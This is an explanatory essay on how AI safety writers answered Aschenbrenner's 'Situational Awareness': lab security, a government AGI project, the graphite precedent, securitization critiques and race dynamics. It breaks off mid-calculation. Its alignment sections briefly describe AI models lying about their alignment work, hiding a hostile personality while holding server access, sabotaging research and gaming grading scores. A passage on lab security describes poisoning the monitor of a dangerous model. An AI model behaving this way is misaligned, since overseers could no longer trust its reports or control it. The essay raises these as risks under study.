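# How AI safety and rationalist writers responded to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

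## What Aschenbrenner proposed

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He expected it by about 2030. He argued that American AI companies must protect their work from Chinese espionage, and that the US government will, and should, lead the effort to build superintelligence. The essays drew long responses in personal newsletters and on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites where people worried about AI risk debate it. Most respondents agreed with him on security but were divided over the race with China.

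*Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner two months before he published the essays, by his account for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document. He launched an AI investment fund alongside the essays, so he had a financial interest in the boom he forecast. He estimated that a few hundred people understood what was coming, mostly AI company staff and others in San Francisco. He wrote for everyone else, and much of the text reads as an appeal to Washington.

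Scholars of international relations call this kind of appeal *securitization*, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. In March 2020, for example, governments presented Covid as a threat to life on a mass scale, and people accepted stay-at-home orders that they would not have taken seriously in January. *National securitization* means presenting a rival state as a threat to the nation, while *humanity macrosecuritization* means presenting the technology itself as a threat to humanity as a whole.

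Aschenbrenner bases his case mainly on national security. "AGI is an existential challenge for the national security of the United States," he writes, referring to artificial general intelligence, or AI at about the level of a human expert. He wants measures far outside normal politics: trillions of dollars from Congress, a merger of the leading labs, and constant monitoring of their researchers. He expects Washington to respond to AGI as it did to Covid, late and then all at once.

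### From automated research to military dominance

Aschenbrenner starts from trend lines, which he measures in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that the computing power behind the largest models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that better methods, which get the same result from less computing, add about as much again. At those rates, four years would bring a 10,000-fold gain, though he projects a gain of about 100,000-fold for the four years after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. He compares the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He finds it "strikingly plausible" that another improvement of that size, plus the tools and training that turn a chatbot into an agent, will let models do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

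That would set off an *intelligence explosion*, a period of rapid progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips available by then could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, soon at ten or more times human speed. He expects them to make a decade of progress in methods in a year or less. He acknowledges that they would have to share a limited supply of computing for their experiments, which he regards as the most important bottleneck, and that the last tenth of the job may take another year or two to automate. He replies that a roughly millionfold increase in research effort need only speed up progress tenfold for his conclusion to hold. The best counterargument he had heard came from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers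 in universities add so little to progress at the leading labs if extra effort counts for so much.

Aschenbrenner argues that whoever gets through the intelligence explosion first would hold a decisive military advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he cites the 1991 Gulf War as an example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition suffered 292 deaths, and Iraq suffered 20,000 to 50,000. He argues that if superintelligence produces a century's worth of advances in military technology in less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could give a similar advantage.

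Aschenbrenner extends the claim to nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors. The Gulf War doesn't support this part of the claim, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Aschenbrenner supports it with a list of possible inventions. This part matters because a lead in AI does not give what he calls "complete dominance" over a rival whose nuclear deterrent still works.

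In 2024, China's models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American labs. Aschenbrenner thought China could catch up by building more data centers and stealing American labs' methods. Huawei's AI chips gave perhaps a third to half as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's, but he thought a determined state could absorb the extra cost. Electricity would matter more, because the largest clusters he foresaw would draw 100 gigawatts, and in the previous decade China had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. He expected American labs to stay well ahead in methods if they could keep them secret.

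### What to protect, and how

*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. *Algorithmic secrets* are a lab's unpublished methods for training better models. Aschenbrenner worries most that a rival will steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion, start an explosion of its own, and eliminate the American lead.

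He nonetheless put the secrets first because they needed protection years before the weights did. The weights that matter did not exist in 2024, and a stolen copy of GPT-4 would have helped China little. But the labs were already working out the methods that would get them past the "data wall", the point at which they run out of internet text to train on. These methods were also easy to steal, since thousands of employees knew them and a thief could learn the essentials of a training recipe in an hour-long call. In the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest.

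Half an order of magnitude a year is a factor of about 3.2, so a lab whose methods are one year ahead gets as much out of its chips as a rival gets out of three times as many. A two-year lead is equivalent to having ten times the chips, and a four-year lead to a hundred times, which matches Aschenbrenner's estimate that well-kept secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power. He thinks US export controls on advanced chips raise the cost of computing for Chinese labs perhaps threefold, so one year of leaked methods would cancel their effect. His estimate holds only if Chinese labs do not find the same methods themselves in the meantime.

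Some of the remedies are ordinary. Quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and AI labs could copy their habits at once. Google DeepMind, which Aschenbrenner thought perhaps the most secure of the labs, put itself at level 0 on a scale where level 3 would hold off North Korea and level 4 would give a lab some chance against the most capable states. For the higher levels he expects:

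- data centers with no connection to outside networks, guarded like military bases, for running models as well as for training them;
- security clearances, integrity tests and constant monitoring for researchers, with less freedom to leave;
- all research in the sealed rooms that governments use for classified work;
- sign-off by several people before anyone runs code, and regular attack tests by the National Security Agency or a similar body.

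He argues that only a government can do much of this. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that, even after a private crash program, China could probably steal the weights if it made that its first priority.

Aschenbrenner grants that tighter security would slow American research by perhaps 10%, and he treats this as a collective action problem. A lab that tightens security alone falls behind its competitors, but if every lab does it, the country's lead over China still grows at 90% of full speed. Without security, he argues, the country has no lead however fast its labs work, because China gets everything they find. He adds that tightening security gradually would hurt less than the sudden crackdown he expects Washington to impose otherwise.

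### The Project

Aschenbrenner expected a government-led American effort to build superintelligence, which he calls *The Project*, to be under way some time between late 2026 and 2028. He models it on the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than on outright nationalization, though he allows that nationalization could happen. The labs and the big cloud companies would merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the government, Congress would fund it, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thinks security alone would justify the project. He also thinks that no chief executive should have sole command of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and that startups competing for customers would race through the dangerous period.

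Aschenbrenner proposes two circles of countries. The inner circle would be a coalition of democracies that builds superintelligence together. Candidates include Japan, South Korea, Britain and other NATO members. He compares it to the Quebec Agreement, under which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. The outer circle would include other states, even dictatorships. They would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the coalition will not use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. China would get such an offer once it was clear that America would win the race.

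Aschenbrenner writes that his "main claim is not normative, but descriptive." He thinks a government project is coming whatever anyone wants, and that the open questions are when it will start and whether it will be competent. But he also calls The Project the only sane option and wants it to start early, so he is recommending it as well as predicting it. Critics replied that such a forecast can be self-fulfilling.

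Safety in Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the *lead*, the time by which one country is ahead of its nearest rival. He thinks alignment, making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, is unsolved but solvable, and that much of the work will happen during the intelligence explosion. A country one or two years ahead could then stop for six months to check its systems, or devote much of its computing power to alignment. A country only one or two months ahead could do neither, because any pause might give its rival a decisive advantage.

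Aschenbrenner rules out an AI treaty on similar grounds. He argues that Cold War arms control held because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. With AI, he thinks a lead of a few months would be decisive, which would make a secret crash program too tempting.

Aschenbrenner thinks that a close race to superintelligence almost certainly ends badly, whoever wins. The security measures and the merger of the labs are meant to prevent a close race, and he wants America to use its lead to work on safety and reach a settlement with the losers. He mostly just hopes that a government with such a lead would agree to use it this way. A draft review set out a cruder version of his argument, in which the race is all that matters, America might lose it, and so America should do everything in its power to win. Aschenbrenner was shown the draft and confirmed that this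 is not what he is saying.

### The graphite precedent

Aschenbrenner cites an episode from 1940 as evidence that secrecy can decide a contest of this kind. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. For natural uranium, the serious candidates were graphite and heavy water. Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had been urging secrecy on his colleagues for years, asked him not to publish. Fermi lost his temper but eventually withheld the result. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and the German project settled on heavy water. As the story goes, the Germans would have caught the mistake if they had been able to compare Bothe's figure with Fermi's. Aschenbrenner calls heavy water a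 wrong path that "ultimately doomed the German nuclear weapons effort".

The American half of the story is sound. In *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 Physics Today article, Weart reconstructed it from letters and interviews. He dates Fermi's measurement to the spring of 1940, while Aschenbrenner dates it to the fall, and he credits the decision to George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist who asked Fermi to keep quiet. Weart also thought publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

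The German half has held up less well. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, re-examined the German wartime reports and re-ran Bothe's experiment in a modern simulation. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate an absorption of at most 7.8 millibarns from its carbon, and Bothe reported 9.2 for his graphite. The corrected figure is about 7.7, barely inside the limit, while the American graphites come out between 4.1 and 5.5.

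Most of the difference came from boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. American manufacturers could use exceptionally pure petroleum coke, but German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, and the steel industry needed whatever coke was left. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. The army review that gave up on graphite in February 1942 mentioned the impurity and judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Knowing Fermi's number would have given the Germans little they could use. Park and colleagues trace the story of Bothe's blunder largely to Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, who blamed Bothe after the war.

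There is also some doubt about whether Germany had a bomb project to misdirect. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) concludes that a German bomb program "was never started". It disputes the view of Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, that the scientists went as far as they could with the materials they had. Both sides agree that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort that a bomb required.

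Aschenbrenner could have found a better precedent a year earlier. In April 1939 Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris turned down a similar plea from Szilard and published an estimate of how many neutrons each splitting uranium atom releases. As Weart recounts, the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, German scientists wrote to two ministries about it, and official research programs followed in Germany and Britain. Secrecy could also tip off a rival. Richard Rhodes, whose history of the bomb was Aschenbrenner's source for the graphite story, writes that Soviet physicists guessed in 1940 that America had a program, because the names of prominent scientists had disappeared from the journals.

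## Agreement on securing the labs, disagreement on what a lead would buy

Most of Aschenbrenner's critics agreed that the labs need better security, including some who think the race he wants to win would kill everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, put rough probabilities on most of the essays' claims. He called security his biggest agreement with Aschenbrenner and thought the case for it holds regardless of the rest of the argument. He was 95% confident that the labs could not keep out a determined state and 90% confident that they must improve now, or 98% if they have no hidden defenses. He gave 85% to the claim that the government has to help and 95% to the claim that it has to insist on better security.

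Mowshowitz was much less sure about algorithmic secrets, which Aschenbrenner wanted to protect first. He gave only a 45% chance that the secrets of 2024 would matter for building far more advanced systems, though he thought it much more likely if AI develops as fast as Aschenbrenner expects. Mowshowitz also opposed speeding up American research, and wrote that better security would be necessary but not sufficient to change his mind.

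Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence research, agreed that superintelligence looks 5 to 15 years away rather than 50. He also agreed that the labs must make secrecy a top priority. But he compared the technology to a doomsday device that destroys whoever builds it, and wanted the United States to lead an alliance that prohibits AI smarter than humans. As a first step, governments would confine advanced AI work to a few monitored computing centers, under the same rules for every member country and with no government exempt. Companies could still rent the chips, and the members could shut everything down once enough of them agreed.

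Others took a similar position more briefly. The journalist Kelsey Piper found it outrageous that OpenAI had, by Aschenbrenner's account, called his worries about Chinese espionage racist. She found it equally outrageous to start an arms race for fear that the other side will win it. She wanted a strong safety culture at the labs and hard diplomatic work to avoid a second Cold War. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought much of Aschenbrenner's analysis was good but called racing China to AGI "one of the literally worst things someone could try to achieve."

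These writers want security for different reasons. A security measure that halved the pace of American research would ruin Aschenbrenner's plan, which depends on a lead, but would suit Bensinger's.

### Objections to secrecy

Some readers thought labs should respond to espionage by keeping fewer secrets. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher, praised the essays but argued that real innovation happens in the open, so America should publish its methods and release its models to stay ahead of China. There is some precedent for this, since Aschenbrenner notes that the labs published nearly everything until about 2022, and American labs led the field in those years. Mowshowitz agreed that openness speeds up research and spreads useful AI, but he could not see how it would beat China, since Chinese labs can copy whatever Americans publish. That is a good answer to Gupta's argument about competition, but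 it has less force against someone who cares more about fast progress than about who is ahead.

Peter Jordan's *Hot Take*, a short post on the EA Forum, objects that each improvement in security should attract more money and more competitors to the race for AGI. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so only a philanthropist would pay for it. Companies and states would have a huge incentive to race if theft were impossible, because the first to build AGI could then dominate everyone else. Jordan acknowledged that the facts were against him, since OpenAI had just raised $40 billion even though state hackers could almost certainly steal from the leading labs. He also set aside misuse by criminals and terrorists, and granted that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about that.

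Investors may expect to earn their money back before a thief can compete with them, since a thief also needs chips and customers. Jordan's argument applies better to governments, because they want power over their rivals, but in that case it conflicts with Aschenbrenner's. Good security makes winning more valuable, which attracts competitors, but it also leaves them further behind, which gives the leader less reason to hurry. The second effect matters only if the competitors can't build the same thing on their own.

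Tighter security would also slow the labs' work. Aschenbrenner used a slowdown of 10% in his argument. In 2025 a researcher at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, argued in a personal capacity that people in the field strongly underestimate the slowdown. Staff would have to wait for approval to run experiments or use a new tool. They could discuss ideas with fewer colleagues, and they could not freely use the newest models to speed up their own work. Safety research might suffer most, because much of it consists of probing the most capable model available, and everyone with that access is a security risk. The researcher also pointed out that a spy could do great harm without stealing anything. A lab can limit what leaves its network, but it has to let in large amounts of training data, which an attacker could use to corrupt the system that monitors a dangerous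 model. The researcher still thought the labs should accept the slowdown for the sake of security.

Aschenbrenner compares a lead that grows at 90% of full speed with no lead at all, which leaves out what Chinese labs discover on their own. If they would advance at 70% of the full American pace without theft, the American lead would grow by 0.3 years per year with perfect security and no slowdown, by 0.2 years with a 10% slowdown, and not at all with a 30% slowdown. Even a 30% slowdown would be better than losing the whole lead to theft, but how much security adds to the lead depends on the size of the slowdown and how quickly Chinese labs advance on their own.

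It is also unclear how well anyone can keep a lab's methods secret. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research institute RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways those methods can get out. A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff. The experts thought leaks through people were highly feasible for every class of attacker, even the weakest. Some of the most valuable ideas are also easy to steal. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is simple enough that an eavesdropper could learn it from a phone call.

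Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. They think an ordinary company could manage the lower levels of protection, which would stop most criminals and many disgruntled employees. The highest level, meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, could require researchers to live on site and would bar them from working in more than one of the most sensitive areas. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so restricting them to one would interfere with their research. The experts mostly agreed that such measures work and are expensive, but disagreed about whether the secrets are worth the expense.

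Staffing is another difficulty. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China by some measures, and the government might never finish its background checks on many of them. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, predicted that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, replied that the strictest rules need to apply only to the small groups who work directly with the weights of the best models. That makes protecting weights look feasible, but it does little to protect methods that many more people have to know.

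### How Chinese labs kept up

Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China by June 2026. By then Chinese labs were close to the frontier, though it is uncertain how much leaks had helped them. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an EA Forum post written with substantial help from an AI model, estimates that the best Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, are about three to six months behind the leading American ones and sell for a fraction of the price. At the rate of progress Aschenbrenner assumed for methods, a lead of that length is equivalent to having 1.3 to 1.8 times as many chips, well short of the 10 to 100 times he had hoped for.

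The true gap may be wider, since American labs have stronger unreleased models. One commenter on the scorecard thought that the open models were still far behind and that investors were clearly betting on a lasting advantage. The scorecard's author replied that if anyone can download a nearly equal model a few months later, securing the labs delays rivals but doesn't deny them the technology.

Theft is one of several ways Chinese labs could have kept up, and it has certainly happened. In early 2024, American prosecutors announced the arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google. The scorecard does not trace the newer Chinese models to any stolen secret, but this is weak evidence against theft, because successful theft can go undetected.

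Another is *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly from the outputs of OpenAI's o1. Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody knew how to reliably prevent this once a model is online. Chinese labs can also read what Americans publish, and they make discoveries of their own. According to the scorecard, the research group Epoch AI judged two of DeepSeek's changes to its models' design to be real innovations.

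DeepSeek's R1 is a good test of Aschenbrenner's forecast. In *Situational Awareness* he listed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, among the secret methods that might get the labs past the data wall. OpenAI used it to train o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and released the model in September 2024 without explaining how it was made. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 with a paper describing how it trained the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

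So China got at least one breakthrough of the kind Aschenbrenner had in mind, well before his deadline, but there is no public proof that it did so in the way he predicted. This matters for his remedy because guards and background checks, which might have stopped a spy, would not have stopped a paying customer from saving o1's answers, or a capable research team from seeing what o1 could do and working out how it did it.

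### The request to pause cryptography research

In 2026 the US government faced a smaller version of the same problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared China could steal it. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the NSA wanted a small team that coordinates closely with it to do any further research.

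The two companies responded in a joint statement on December 5, saying they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

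R1 supports Goldwasser's point about how quickly others catch up. Even so, a few months of secrecy are useful here because companies can use them to replace vulnerable encryption, as the NSA has publicly urged. The companies also kept the matter quiet from the summer until December, which is better than you would expect from Aschenbrenner's description of labs that leak everything at parties. The officials wanted the work to slow down because China might steal it, whereas Aschenbrenner wants the labs to tighten security so that they can keep going.

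### Spending the lead on alignment

If secrecy only gains time, its value depends on the work done in that time. Aschenbrenner wants to use the lead for alignment research, and he expects AI systems to do most of it. Today's main alignment method relies on people to rate a model's answers, and he thinks it will fail once models do work that people can't judge. His example is a model writing a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. No human rater could tell whether that code had a security hole.

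*Situational Awareness* proposes to "muddle through" in two stages. People would first align models only somewhat smarter than themselves. Aschenbrenner thinks this is feasible because judging work is easier than doing it, because AI assistants can point reviewers to suspicious passages, and because good behavior learned on easy tasks often carries over to hard ones. He had worked on the last idea at OpenAI, where he and his colleagues used a small model to supervise a larger one and closed part of the gap between them. If people could trust the resulting models, they would then have them work on aligning much smarter successors.

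Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the models might lie about their own alignment research, and that this research might fall behind work on making models more capable, where success is easier to measure. Richard Ngo, a former colleague at OpenAI, described a scenario in which a model develops a second, hostile personality during training and hides it. The lab then sets the model to work on its own code, with access to its servers.

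Mowshowitz thinks Aschenbrenner is most mistaken about alignment. He gave a 20% chance that alignment is an ordinary engineering problem, and a 5% chance that rules a human could understand would be enough to restrain a superintelligence. He doubts that, in the cases that matter most, judging work is easier than doing it. He also doubts that a lab would know when to use its lead, since nobody can tell in advance which new model will be dangerous.

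His estimates still show why a lead is attractive. With several extra years and large resources, he put the chance of solving alignment at about 40%. With little time it was about 10%. If people do solve it, and keep the first superintelligences contained while they decide what to do next, he gave 75% to things going well. Mowshowitz did not multiply these figures, and he warned readers that he held them lightly and that they might not be consistent. Taken at face value, they give:

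- with a lead of several years, 0.40 × 0.75 = 30%;
- with little time, 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5%.

The lead quadruples the chance of a good outcome, but the plan still fails 70% of the time. Aschenbrenner can emphasize the improvement and Mowshowitz the remaining risk of failure while agreeing on the numbers.

The 30% also assumes that America gets the lead. If the chance of that is 50%, the overall figure falls to about 19%. Mowshowitz's 40% is for a lead of "multiple years," while Aschenbrenner hopes for one or two. The gap in mid-2026 was a few months, which is closer to the 7.5% case. Mowshowitz said he would be thrilled with a plan that had a 90% chance of working and would settle for substantially less, because every option looks bad to him. He and Aschenbrenner agree that if either changed his mind about how hard alignment is, many of his other conclusions would change too. Bensinger thinks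 a year or two is hopelessly short. He would take the project seriously if superintelligence were 50 or 150 years away and researchers already understood the basics.

These estimates depend heavily on whether AI can do alignment research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, arguing that much of the work resembles biology or computer science, where people are fairly good at telling good results from bad. He thinks AI that can do those sciences should also be able to do that kind of alignment research, unless the models deliberately sabotage it. He is less confident about work closer to philosophy or forecasting. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) examines a plan much like Aschenbrenner's, in which developers first confirm that their AI researchers are not secretly pursuing their own goals, then use them to build the safety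 case for each new generation. By the paper's definition, a model could pass that first check and still misbehave on individual tasks, for example by gaming the score it is graded on. That would be hard to catch in alignment research, which Aschenbrenner admits has few trustworthy measures of success.

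## The charge that a national-security framing creates the race

Aschenbrenner says he is predicting a race with China and a government takeover of the labs. Several critics replied that the prediction would help cause both. Gideon Futerman made the fullest version of this charge in *Against Aschenbrenner*, posted on the EA Forum in July 2024 under the username Deogin. He calls *Situational Awareness* "performative" rather than descriptive, arguing that if enough people in Washington believe the nation's survival depends on building superintelligence first, they will start the race that Aschenbrenner describes.

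### Threats to the nation and threats to humanity

Futerman starts from securitization theory, stressing that the number of lives at stake does not decide whether people treat a danger as a security issue. He imagines a country that builds a coal plant near its neighbor's border. The smoke kills ten of the neighbor's citizens a year, yet nobody would expect the neighbor to bomb the plant. If the country fired a missile that killed five people, the neighbor would consider bombing the launch site.

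With AI, people can choose which threat to talk about, and the choice affects the remedy. National securitization usually leads to military strength and deterrence, while humanity macrosecuritization usually leads to mutual restraint and limits on what any state may build. Futerman thinks the two normally compete, because a government that believes it must win a race will not agree to stop.

Futerman takes his evidence from the doctoral thesis of Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar at the University of Toronto. In a tribute after his death, Lecavalier and Stiles (2023) describe Sears's work as an attempt to understand why great powers do or do not cooperate on human-made threats. Sears's cases were the control of atomic energy in the 1940s, nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, AI,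 the climate emergency and biodiversity loss. According to Futerman, wherever states failed badly, a narrative about national survival had prevailed over one about human survival. He counts the ozone hole, nuclear winter, non-proliferation and biological weapons as full or partial successes.

The failure that matters most for AI is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not give up building one until the Americans gave up theirs. Both governments came to fear losing an arms race more than the weapons themselves.

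The thesis abstract, reprinted in the EA Forum memorial *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, identifies great-power consensus or rivalry as the central dynamic behind success and failure. This finding would weaken Futerman's argument if rivalry produces both the national framing and the failure to cooperate, because an essayist who picks a different framing would then not change much. The successes are also weaker evidence than they look. Industry could find substitutes for the chemicals that destroy ozone, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program after signing the 1972 convention against such weapons.

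Speaking in humanity's name can have its own dangers. Responding to a paper by Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in the subtitle of *Existential security* whether the idea means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power".

### What the essay puts first

Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in "Situational Awareness" and six of "humanity." Of the seven uses of "existential," only one clearly refers to the danger AGI poses to humanity, while three refer to an "existential race" with China. Even Aschenbrenner's worst fear about the intelligence explosion is that a rival will steal the means to start one.

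Futerman seems right about the order of Aschenbrenner's priorities, though word counts are a crude measure. Aschenbrenner does take the wider danger seriously. He writes in *Situational Awareness* that humanity barely avoided destroying itself in the Cold War, and that AI could put far worse weapons within reach of terrorists. But he presents these dangers as further reasons for America to lead.

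Futerman also objects that Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause in a few words and that his reasoning is circular. Aschenbrenner says the contest with China makes a pause impossible, then justifies the contest by saying a pause is impossible.

Another argument is that if AGI turns out to cost ten or a hundred times more than Aschenbrenner expects, only a government could pay for it, and a government would do so only if it had already decided that national survival was at stake. Without that decision, AGI would arrive much later, and states could agree to a pause by not spending money they had not wanted to spend anyway. The evidence so far counts against this argument. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* finds that investment has exceeded Aschenbrenner's projections, and companies have raised the money without a government project.

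### The Manhattan Project as a warning

Aschenbrenner compares his circle to "Szilard and Oppenheimer and Teller". Futerman thinks the comparison should have worried him. Szilard and Oppenheimer helped create the bomb and later failed to get it under control. Most of the physicists who campaigned for international control began after the war, when they had lost much of their access and influence, and officials who wanted supremacy easily outmaneuvered them. Teller wanted supremacy too, and in the 1980s he helped persuade Washington of false claims about Soviet capabilities.

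A security establishment can evidently believe it is in a close race when it isn't. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany and continued after the German effort had failed. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor when the United States was ahead.

Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the lead for safety has a serious problem. US officials would have to convince themselves that survival depends on winning in order to build the lead, then relax just as they were about to win. Aschenbrenner has a precedent of his own, since the United States did use its nuclear strength to offer other countries peaceful technology if they renounced the bomb. That kept the number of nuclear states small, and Futerman lists it as a partial success. But it did not slow the United States and the Soviet Union, which went on to build tens of thousands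 of warheads.

Futerman does not oppose securing the labs. He thinks governments could require better cybersecurity and limit the spread of model weights through normal politics, the way they regulate other industries. This is plausible for the lower levels of protection in the RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. But the highest level could require researchers to live on site, and it is harder to imagine an ordinary regulator ordering that.

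### How readers answered Futerman

A commenter on LessWrong criticized the step from Sears's cases to AI. Futerman had written that if the national framing leads to "macrosecuritization failure", it is "definitionally" dangerous. Sears defines this failure as states doing too little to reduce the danger, so the definition already includes the conclusion. The commenter replied that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Futerman conceded that his wording was poor and that the definition is slippery, since states might deal with a threat even if the appeal to humanity fails. His claim then depends on whether the national framing caused the failures in Sears's cases, and he summarized those cases only briefly.

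The same commenter could not see why an appeal to humanity would work for AI, and was moving toward Aschenbrenner's view. He thought Donald Trump was likely to win the 2024 election, and said Trump's running mate, JD Vance, seemed to regard AI safety as a front for "wokeness". National security officials, he said, might be the only people with enough influence over Republicans to get anything done. Futerman answered that pessimism about one strategy is no reason to adopt one of the most dangerous alternatives, and that technical standards and safety tests don't require an emergency. The commenter asked what else was left if a pause was also unlikely. He wanted to talk to security officials without asking for a Manhattan Project, but expected that talking to them would lead more or less inevitably to one.

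He had a point about who can act. When the government asked AI companies to slow some of their work in 2026, the National Security Agency made the request to pause cryptography research. But part of the reason was fear of Chinese theft, the motive Futerman distrusts.

Aschenbrenner's essay had convinced another reader that national security was the most promising route, but he said Futerman's post left him "a little chastened". A third reader thought Futerman had shown that Aschenbrenner's conclusion was not inevitable, but still thought Aschenbrenner was more likely to be right about the best course.

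Other critics focused on the essay's rhetoric. One EA Forum writer, who doubts that AGI is near, compared it to propaganda and conspiracy theories. In this writer's view, the essay makes everyone who disagrees look oblivious by claiming that only a few hundred people can see what is coming. It also treats China as a formidable rival that nonetheless has to steal its ideas, and it largely ignores Europe. On LessWrong, a reader who accepted much of Aschenbrenner's analysis disliked the word "inevitable" and the promise of riches for early believers, and felt that he was trying to bring about a future by predicting it. Someone replied that these were empirical claims and that there is nothing wrong with making them if they are true. That is a fair defense of most forecasts, but it works less well for a forecast about what governments will do, because governments can read the forecast and respond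 to it.

### Whether the essay could wake China

The political writer Richard Hanania described how the essay might help cause the race it predicts. When the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Aschenbrenner whether the essay might alert China, Aschenbrenner said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read it. Hanania thinks they will, and this worries him because Chinese leaders have often imported ideas from the West, from communism to the fears of overpopulation behind the one-child policy. He argues that if American officials come to treat AI as a military matter, Chinese officials will copy them, whether or not anyone in Beijing has read Aschenbrenner.

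Hanania's best evidence is biotechnology. Chinese policy is stricter than American policy, though some Western enthusiasts expected China to breed a generation of genetically enhanced children. A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years after he edited the genes of human embryos that became babies. Hanania concludes that governments often do what their peers consider appropriate rather than calculating what would make them powerful. He would secure the labs quietly and avoid describing AI as a national security issue. He adds that if superintelligence is only two or three years away, China may not recognize its importance in time to compete, in which case America has no need to race.

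China was less oblivious than this suggests. The American export controls on chips, which Aschenbrenner praised, were in force long before he published, and the Chinese government could plainly see from them how Washington viewed the technology.

Mowshowitz makes a related objection from decision theory. He says Aschenbrenner mostly reasons by causal decision theory, in which you judge an action by what it causes and treat the other side's choice as fixed. By that reasoning, America should race whatever China does, because China is either going to race anyway or going to hold back and let America win. Chinese planners who reason the same way will race too. Mowshowitz prefers functional decision theory, in which you consider what follows if everyone who reasons as you do reaches the same decision. On that view, deciding to race is also evidence about what your rival will decide, so restraint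 can be rational for both sides.

How alike the two sides have to be depends on the stakes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, a mutual race 1, racing alone 4 and holding back alone 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival's choice matches yours:

- holding back is worth 3*p*;
- racing is worth *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*.

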